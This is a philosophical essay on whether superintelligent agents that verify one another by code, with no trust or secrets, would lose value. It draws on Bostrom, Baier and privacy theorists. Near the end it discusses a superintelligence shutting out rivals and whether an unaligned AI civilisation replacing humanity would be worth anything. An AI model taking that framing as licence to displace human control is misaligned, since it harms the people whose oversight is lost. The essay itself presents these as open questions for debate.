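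Practices could spread even faster if agents exchanged parts of their minds. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) compares this to bacteria passing genes directly to each other, and suggests that it might make a population more uniform. If friendly traders adopted a more efficient trading module from another agent, they might lose their interest in visits.

Friendly traders can grow in number even as their share of the population shrinks. While there is still unclaimed land or energy, they can double almost as fast as the others. Bostrom distinguishes agents that lose their resources and die out from agents that survive with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. Well-enforced property rights might keep friendly traders in the second group, though he doubts that such rights could protect their property forever against much more powerful rivals.

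Friendship might also still bring in more than it costs. Suppose partners offer the salt trader better terms because she would do more than her contract requires in a flood. If those terms are worth more than 0.3 a month to her, competition will favour friendly traders. But it will favour whichever motive produces such help at the lowest cost, which may not be much like friendship.

Competition can change agents before it removes any of them. Bostrom points out that groups who foresee being outcompeted may cut back on activities they enjoy. The salt trader might give up a friendship she still values because she expects less friendly rivals to take over the trade. If she also deleted her fondness for her friend, an observer might think she had discarded something useless, but she would have kept it if her rivals had kept theirs.

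### An agreement to keep friendship

Such a race to give up friendship can be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two traders value their friends and compete for customers. If only one gives up friends, that trader wins the other's customers. If both do, neither wins customers from the other, and both have lost their friends.

Agents' ability to read each other's code makes friendship unnecessary for trade, but it could also help friendship survive competition. Each trader can submit a program that keeps up her friendships as long as it can verify that the other trader's program does the same. If premises 1 and 2 are true, agents that value a useless practice can often agree to protect it from competition.

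The agreement would be harder to verify than a shipment of salt, because it covers how agents spend their time and what kinds of copies they make. It also has to deal with agents that don't care about friendship, such as an AI that wants only paperclips and would rather go on multiplying. In the earlier example, a 1% tax on unfriendly traders would cancel their advantage, if somebody could collect it. Bostrom proposes a similar policy of taxing the more efficient way of life and subsidizing the one worth keeping.

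He argues that it would work only if it covered everyone. A country that supported friendship at home would grow more slowly than a rival that didn't, and competition between the two countries would then have the same effect as competition between traders. He concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, could control the process. This could be a world government, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or a moral code that everyone helps to enforce. Byrnes is also somewhat hopeful about avoiding a race to become more ruthless, mostly because he expects one superintelligence to shut out all its competitors. He finds that prospect terrifying in almost every other respect.

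Bostrom also describes how such an alliance might form without anyone planning it. If agents with different values fought over resources, coalitions would compete for members. Agents that wanted to keep their friendships could join a coalition in return for protection. Human allies often break promises like this after they win, but these agents might be able to scan each other's minds and permanently bind themselves to their promises.

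Friendship could still disappear gradually with no rivals left. Millidge doubts that freedom from competition preserves values, because most random changes would make them strange. Exact copying would prevent accidental changes between generations, but agents also change as they learn and add abilities. Bostrom suggests that an agent could give others the power to reverse any change to itself that it would have rejected beforehand. The salt trader could give that power to a copy of herself made before the change, which would compare her with her earlier self. The copy would have to stay unchanged, because if it learned alongside her, it might lose its fondness for the grain trader at the same time and see nothing to correct.

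## Whether a society without trust or secrets would be worth less

If the first four premises are true, superintelligent agents would check every agreement and would no longer trust each other, follow shared rules or pass on a way of life. According to premise 5, their society would then have little or no value. No theorem about programs can settle whether premise 5 is true, because that depends on what makes anything valuable.

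### Three theories of value

According to *hedonism*, only experience has value in itself, so a hedonist would ask whether the agents are conscious and whether they feel good. Replacing trust with proof would matter only if it changed how they felt, and it might. In her Tanner Lectures, Baier says that trust has its own "feel", which people notice most when they miss it, for example after moving from a friendly neighbourhood to a tense one. But an agent with proof that its neighbours are harmless could feel just as safe, and none of them would betray it. Suppose the salt trader gets a warm feeling worth 2 each time she relies on a partner's goodwill, but one partner in 20 betrays her, and her misery counts as a loss of 60. She then loses an average of 3 per deal to betrayal, which is more than the 2 she gains, so she would be happier with proofs even if they gave her no warm feeling.

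A hedonist should fear a society with no experiences in it, and Bostrom describes how competition could produce one. Uploaded minds might buy arithmetic from a specialist program, then language, and finally decisions about their own lives. More efficient rivals would outcompete those that kept doing these things themselves. In the end there might be structures more intricate than anything today, but none of them would be conscious. Bostrom calls this an uninhabited society, because nobody would be there to benefit from its wealth. To a hedonist it would be worthless even if its members had elaborate customs and relied on each other without checking.

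According to *preference theories*, things go well for someone to the extent that they get what they want. If competition has forced the agents to give up friendship, they have lost something if they want friends, but not if they only want to prove theorems. One difficulty is that a lonely agent could apparently improve its life by deleting its wish for company. Some preference theorists therefore count only what an agent would want if it were well informed and thinking clearly. But a superintelligent agent might meet both conditions and still not want company.

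Premise 5 is most plausible under an *objective list theory*, which holds that some things are good for us whether or not we want or enjoy them. Such lists often include friendship, love, knowledge and achievement. Bostrom gives a longer list of things that people enjoy for their own sake and thinks that a world of conscious workers without them would be "radically impoverished".

Most of the things on his list don't require doubt about other people. Food, dancing and scientific discovery would be just as good among agents who knew that nobody would cheat them. Jokes and games do need some ignorance. A joke isn't funny if you have already read the ending in the teller's mind, and chess isn't much of a game against someone who can read your plans. But the players only need to hide their plans until the game is over, and they could still prove to each other that neither will cheat.

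Love and friendship are harder cases, because there are serious arguments that complete certainty would spoil them.

### Being open to harm

Baier points out that nobody can create or look after everything they value on their own. Conversation, theatre and chamber music all take other people, and anyone who can help with them can also do harm. A quartet's second violinist, for example, could wreck its concert. The other three players accept this vulnerability in order to make the music, but the music would be no worse if they had proof that she would never wreck the concert on purpose.

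Vulnerability may be part of what people value in close relationships. Loving someone seems to involve letting them matter enough to hurt you. A man who told his wife only things she could never use against him would be keeping her at a distance, however kind he was. If agents could rule out betrayal before they risked anything, they would never have to make themselves vulnerable to each other.

But a marriage need not get worse as doubt disappears. After fifty years, a wife may be able to finish her husband's stories and no longer doubt his loyalty. Knowing him so well may even have deepened her love, because she now loves him as he is rather than as she once hoped he was. She can also still be hurt, because he might fall ill or die first, and no proof of his loyalty would protect her from that.

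A defender of premise 5 could answer that the couple earned their certainty over years in which either could have left and each saw the other stay. Two agents that read each other's code when they met would be certain from the start. But much of what the couple value about those years is what they did together, such as raising children and nursing each other through illnesses, and the agents could still have a shared life of some kind. They would lack only the experience of taking a chance on each other. That may be worth something, but few people would pity a couple who had never doubted each other.

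Baier's own test for trust also supports openness. She suggests that a trusting relationship is morally decent only if it could survive each party learning what the other relies on. Suppose a husband relies on his wife's fear of losing her children, while she relies on him not to notice what she does behind his back. If they found this out, she would look for ways to escape his threats and he would start watching her, so the relationship would end. If they rely on each other's love, finding out is more likely to strengthen the relationship. Inspection should therefore end corrupt relationships and spare good ones. Some trust deserves to end, because exploitation and conspiracy also thrive on it.

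Baier also warns that trust is "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even if they were healthy. She therefore advises people not to apply her test unless they already have some reason for distrust. But the damage she has in mind comes from finding out slowly and possibly painfully. She allows that some forms of trust would survive if both parties suddenly became aware of everything, and reading each other's code would be more like that sudden awareness. Asking to read another agent's code also wouldn't be an accusation if everybody routinely read everybody else's.

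### Two friends and a pill

People also admire loyalty because a loyal person could have been disloyal. Suppose two friends take a pill that makes it impossible for either to betray the other. A newspaper later offers one of them $10,000 for the other's secrets, and she turns it down. Her refusal would normally be admirable, but she couldn't have accepted after taking the pill, so perhaps she deserves no credit.

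That depends on how the pill works. Suppose it does nothing unless she is about to betray him, and then stops her. If she turns the money down because she cares about him, the pill never acts, and she does what she would have done without it, for the same reasons. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used a case with this structure in 1969 to argue that people can be responsible for an action even if they couldn't have done anything else. On his view, she deserves as much credit as she would without the pill.

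If the pill stopped her as she was reaching for the phone, she deserves no credit. Her friend might never find out, and would go on wrongly believing she was loyal. Agents that could read each other's motives wouldn't have this problem.

A different pill might stop the money from tempting her, so that she would give up nothing by refusing the money. Kant thought that an action has moral worth only if the person does it from duty, which is easiest to see when they would rather do something else. Aristotle thought that a person of good character wouldn't be tempted. Aristotle seems closer to the truth about friendship, since most of us would prefer a friend who never thought of selling our secrets to one who struggled against the idea every day.

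The friends also chose to take the pill. Each gave up every future chance to gain by betraying the other, which is a bigger gift than turning down one newspaper.

A better objection is that betrayal is sometimes right. If he turns out to have poisoned somebody, she ought to go to the police, and the pill would stop her. But her silence is bad because it harms his victims, and that gives us no reason to think that doubt improves a friendship. A pill with an exception for serious crimes would avoid the problem.

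### Secrets as something to give

Another argument is that closeness requires privacy. *The Value of Privacy for Social Relationships* (Malloggi 2017) discusses two versions, one by the legal philosopher Charles Fried and one by the philosopher James Rachels.

Fried considered people on probation or parole whom the authorities monitor. He argued that we don't trust people we watch like this, and that they have no reason to trust us, because our attitude towards them is "defensive watchfulness". He also described privacy as moral capital, because people who control what others know about them have something to give to those they love.

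Rachels argued that the same control lets people have different kinds of relationships. A man may be playful with his friends, respectful with his mother and a good leader to his workers, without pretending with any of them. According to Santa Clara University's *Why We Care About Privacy*, Rachels thought the closeness of a relationship depends partly on how much the people in it reveal. We tell a friend things we wouldn't tell an acquaintance.

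If all agents could read each other completely, none would have anything left to confide. Fried's moral capital would then be worthless, because it depends on having information that others lack.

But patients often tell a therapist things they have told nobody else, and this doesn't make the therapist their closest friend. The philosopher Jeffrey Reiman raised this objection in 1976. The therapist reveals nothing in return, and Fried thought of friendship and trust as reciprocal, but even people who exchange secrets needn't be friends. Two spies, for example, may each hold evidence of the other's crimes without liking each other.

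Julie Inness's dissertation, *A Response to Some Philosophical Questions About Privacy*, gives a more convincing account. She argues that something is intimate when it draws its meaning for the person from love, liking or care. Telling a secret can express care, but so can sitting up all night with someone who is ill. Agents that can read each other's source code could still do the equivalent of sitting up with someone, since even a very capable agent has limited time and has to choose whom to spend it on.

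Privacy still matters on Inness's account, because it gives people control over intimate decisions, including who has access to them. An agent makes such a decision when it opens its mind to a friend, but it has no decision to make if it can't close its mind to anybody. So a society where nobody can keep a secret would lack something valuable, though it may still contain love.

Losing secrets would also have benefits. *Privacy* (2009), a survey of the philosophical literature, notes that privacy provides cover for most human wrongdoing and then protects the guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon's argument that privacy can help to silence women and hide abuse. Someone deciding whether to give up all secrets would have to weigh the harm to these victims against the pleasures of confiding.

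Whether such a society would be worth less also depends on who can read whom. Malloggi argues that people will speak freely in a political group only if they know that their privacy is protected, but that governments should have no right to privacy because they must answer to their citizens. The argument about superintelligent agents usually rests on the assumption that they can all read each other. But even if all code were open, a strong agent might understand a weak one's code while the weak one could not understand the strong one's. The weak agent would then be in much the same position as Fried's parolee.

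### Two telepaths

Two telepaths who hear each other's every thought can't lie to each other or plan a surprise party for each other. They also lose some control over what sort of people they are to each other. Fried thought that choosing which of our thoughts to express, and to whom, is central to being a certain kind of person. A woman who finds her friend's poem dull, but tells him what she liked about it, has chosen to be tactful. If he were a telepath, he would know she found it dull before she could choose what to tell him.

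But he also hears that she doesn't want to hurt him, and that she did like the third verse. He would be worse off hearing only the first thought than hearing nothing. Hearing everything may be better than either, because it shows him which thoughts she stands by and which she dismisses at once.

If these two are the only telepaths in the world, Fried's theory implies that their friendship is unusually close, because they share with each other what nobody else can know. Likewise, the old married couple are nearly transparent to each other, but their neighbours know little about their marriage. Neither example shows that people could do without privacy from outsiders.

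To test that, suppose everyone is a telepath. Rachels's businessman can still be playful with his friends and serious with his workers, even if each group knows how he treats the other. A teacher whose daughter is in her class does something similar, though everyone in the room knows she is both teacher and mother. People don't seem to need secrecy to have different relationships.

Close relationships may require that other people aren't always listening. The philosopher Robert Gerstein, whom Malloggi also discusses, argued that people take part in intimate relationships as participants, not observers, and that this can change once they know someone is observing and judging them. Rachels imagined two friends who were never alone together. They would have to either behave in front of strangers as close friends do in private or stop behaving like close friends.

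The telepaths could deal with this by agreeing not to listen at certain times. If anyone broke the agreement, the others would hear them listening. Agents that read code could similarly agree to close parts of their minds and let others verify that nobody had looked.

The pressure to disclose need not make this impossible, because buyers assume the worst about a silent seller only if what he hides bears on what they want to know. A buyer learns nothing about a seller's grain from his refusal to show her his love letters. If his program is built in separate parts, he can prove that the part holding the letters has no influence on the shipment, and keep that part closed.

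If his mind is a neural network that doesn't divide so neatly, he could leave the shipment to a small separate program. So the agents could probably keep some secrets if they wanted to and designed themselves for it.

### A city that deals by proof

In a hypothetical city, conscious agents deal with each other only by proof. They have no locks or courts and no need for gossip about who is honest. Their ancestors spent four hours a day guarding, haggling and worrying about cheats. The citizens now spend those hours on painting and music, which they enjoy and are good at.

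A hedonist should approve of this city, and so should a preference theorist, if art is what the citizens want. It also scores well for achievement under an objective list theory, but whether it lacks other goods on the list depends on what the citizens do with their art.

If the citizens play each other's music and borrow each other's styles, they are learning from one another and the city has a culture, even though their business dealings involve little social interaction. If each citizen paints alone and never shows anyone the pictures, the city has reliable contracts but little social life. The second city seems worse than the first because its citizens lack company and an audience. Making it possible for them to cheat each other would not provide either.

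Dealing by contract might even be valuable for its own sake. Sekine's *The Value of Contract and the Politics of Personal Detachment* discusses philosophers who believe this, some of whom value the personal detachment that contracts allow. For example, a trader who needs only a proof can do business with anyone, without belonging to the right family or pleasing a local lord. Sekine agrees that detachment can be valuable, but not for its own sake. It can free people from traditional society, but it can also lead to domination, because people under market conditions may become alienated. If Sekine is right, the citizens' proofs are good or bad because of what they lead to.

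Baier raises a more serious problem when she argues that moral philosophers have focused too much on contracts between adults of roughly equal power, and too little on relationships with children, the ill and the dying. Parents don't look after a baby in exchange for later help, and they would have the same duty to a child they knew would die within ten years.

If the citizens dealt with others *only* through checked agreements, they would have no way to deal with anyone who couldn't check a proof or had nothing to offer. That could include damaged minds, new minds that were still learning, and human beings. The citizens might look after them out of kindness, but then some relationships in the city wouldn't be checked agreements. Without that kindness, the city would be a cruel place for anyone who fell behind. This is a strong reason to think worse of thin sociality, whether or not equals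 need to trust each other.

### A mind with no company

One way to test whether value needs a society is to imagine a single mind that has always been alone. It studies the stars, composes music and enjoys both. Nothing it does involves trust, norms or culture, because there is nobody else. If agents kept merging, as Dai suggested they might, the last one could live like this.

Such a life would probably still be worth something. G. E. Moore, who rejected hedonism, argued in 1903 that the most valuable things by far were the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects. The solitary mind would still have the second. If music needs a tradition, as a critic might say, a mind that had never had company would have to invent its own, whereas a castaway composer brings one from home. That might make its music strange but wouldn't obviously make it worthless.

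So premise 5 is too strong. A society could lose every practice on the list and still contain a great deal of value, as long as its members were conscious and had things to enjoy and create.

A weaker premise is that the society is worth *less* than one with those practices. To assess it, we can separate what company adds from what uncertainty adds. Most people would probably think that two minds that love each other and can read each other completely are much better off than the solitary mind. If the two still loved each other but could never be sure of it, their uncertainty would bring back trust in the ordinary sense, along with jealousy and the possibility of loving someone who is only pretending. Anyone who thinks this an improvement has to value the risk for its own sake, because the pair already had the love that people usually take the risk to get.

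### The debate about unaligned AIs

A related debate is about whether a civilisation of *unaligned* AIs, meaning AIs that don't share human preferences, would be worth anything if it replaced ours. The participants mostly argue about consciousness and what the AIs would want, and say little about whether the AIs would trust each other.

Some utilitarians think that an unaligned civilisation could be about as valuable as ours. On their view, a being matters if it is conscious or has preferences, whether or not it wants what humans want. Even AIs devoted to making paperclips might feel satisfaction whenever they made one, and a person's desire for a luxury watch is not obviously nobler than their desire for paperclips. AIs that learn from human writing would probably also pick up many human ideas about what is worth having.

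These utilitarians doubt that consciousness is rare. Octopuses and humans both seem to have it, although their last common ancestor was a very simple animal that lived more than 530 million years ago. That suggests consciousness evolved at least twice. Several leading theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a computer could process information in the same way.

People on the other side often think of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and of joy, curiosity and friendship as things that humans happen to want. On this view, a machine could be extremely good at achieving goals without having an inner life, so it doesn't matter how many times consciousness has evolved in animals. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objects to the intuition that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they do. He thinks it comes from comparing AIs to our children,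 when we could just as well compare them to the companies we create. An automated company might spread through the universe doing nothing but increasing its profits.

Another argument is that humans should stay in charge for now, because they could hand over to AIs later if that turned out to be better. Keeping this choice open is useful only if humans would choose well. Few people are utilitarians, and most don't strongly want to fill the universe with happy minds. When humans create large numbers of conscious beings, they often do it for their own purposes, as with farm animals.

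If consciousness is this uncertain, a society's chance of being conscious can easily matter more to its expected value than its form does. Suppose a conscious society is worth 100 without trust, norms and a rich culture and 150 with them, and an unconscious society is worth nothing either way. If the first kind of society has a 90% chance of being conscious and the second has a 50% chance, their expected values are 90 and 75. The second has the higher expected value only if its chance of being conscious is more than two-thirds of the first's.

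How the agents feel also matters. For many of them, that may depend mainly on their work, since they could spend far more time producing things than enjoying them. Pain might be of little use to an agent clever enough to foresee harm and avoid it. Fear and stress could be more useful, and so more common. Proof that nobody will cheat them would give the agents one less thing to fear.
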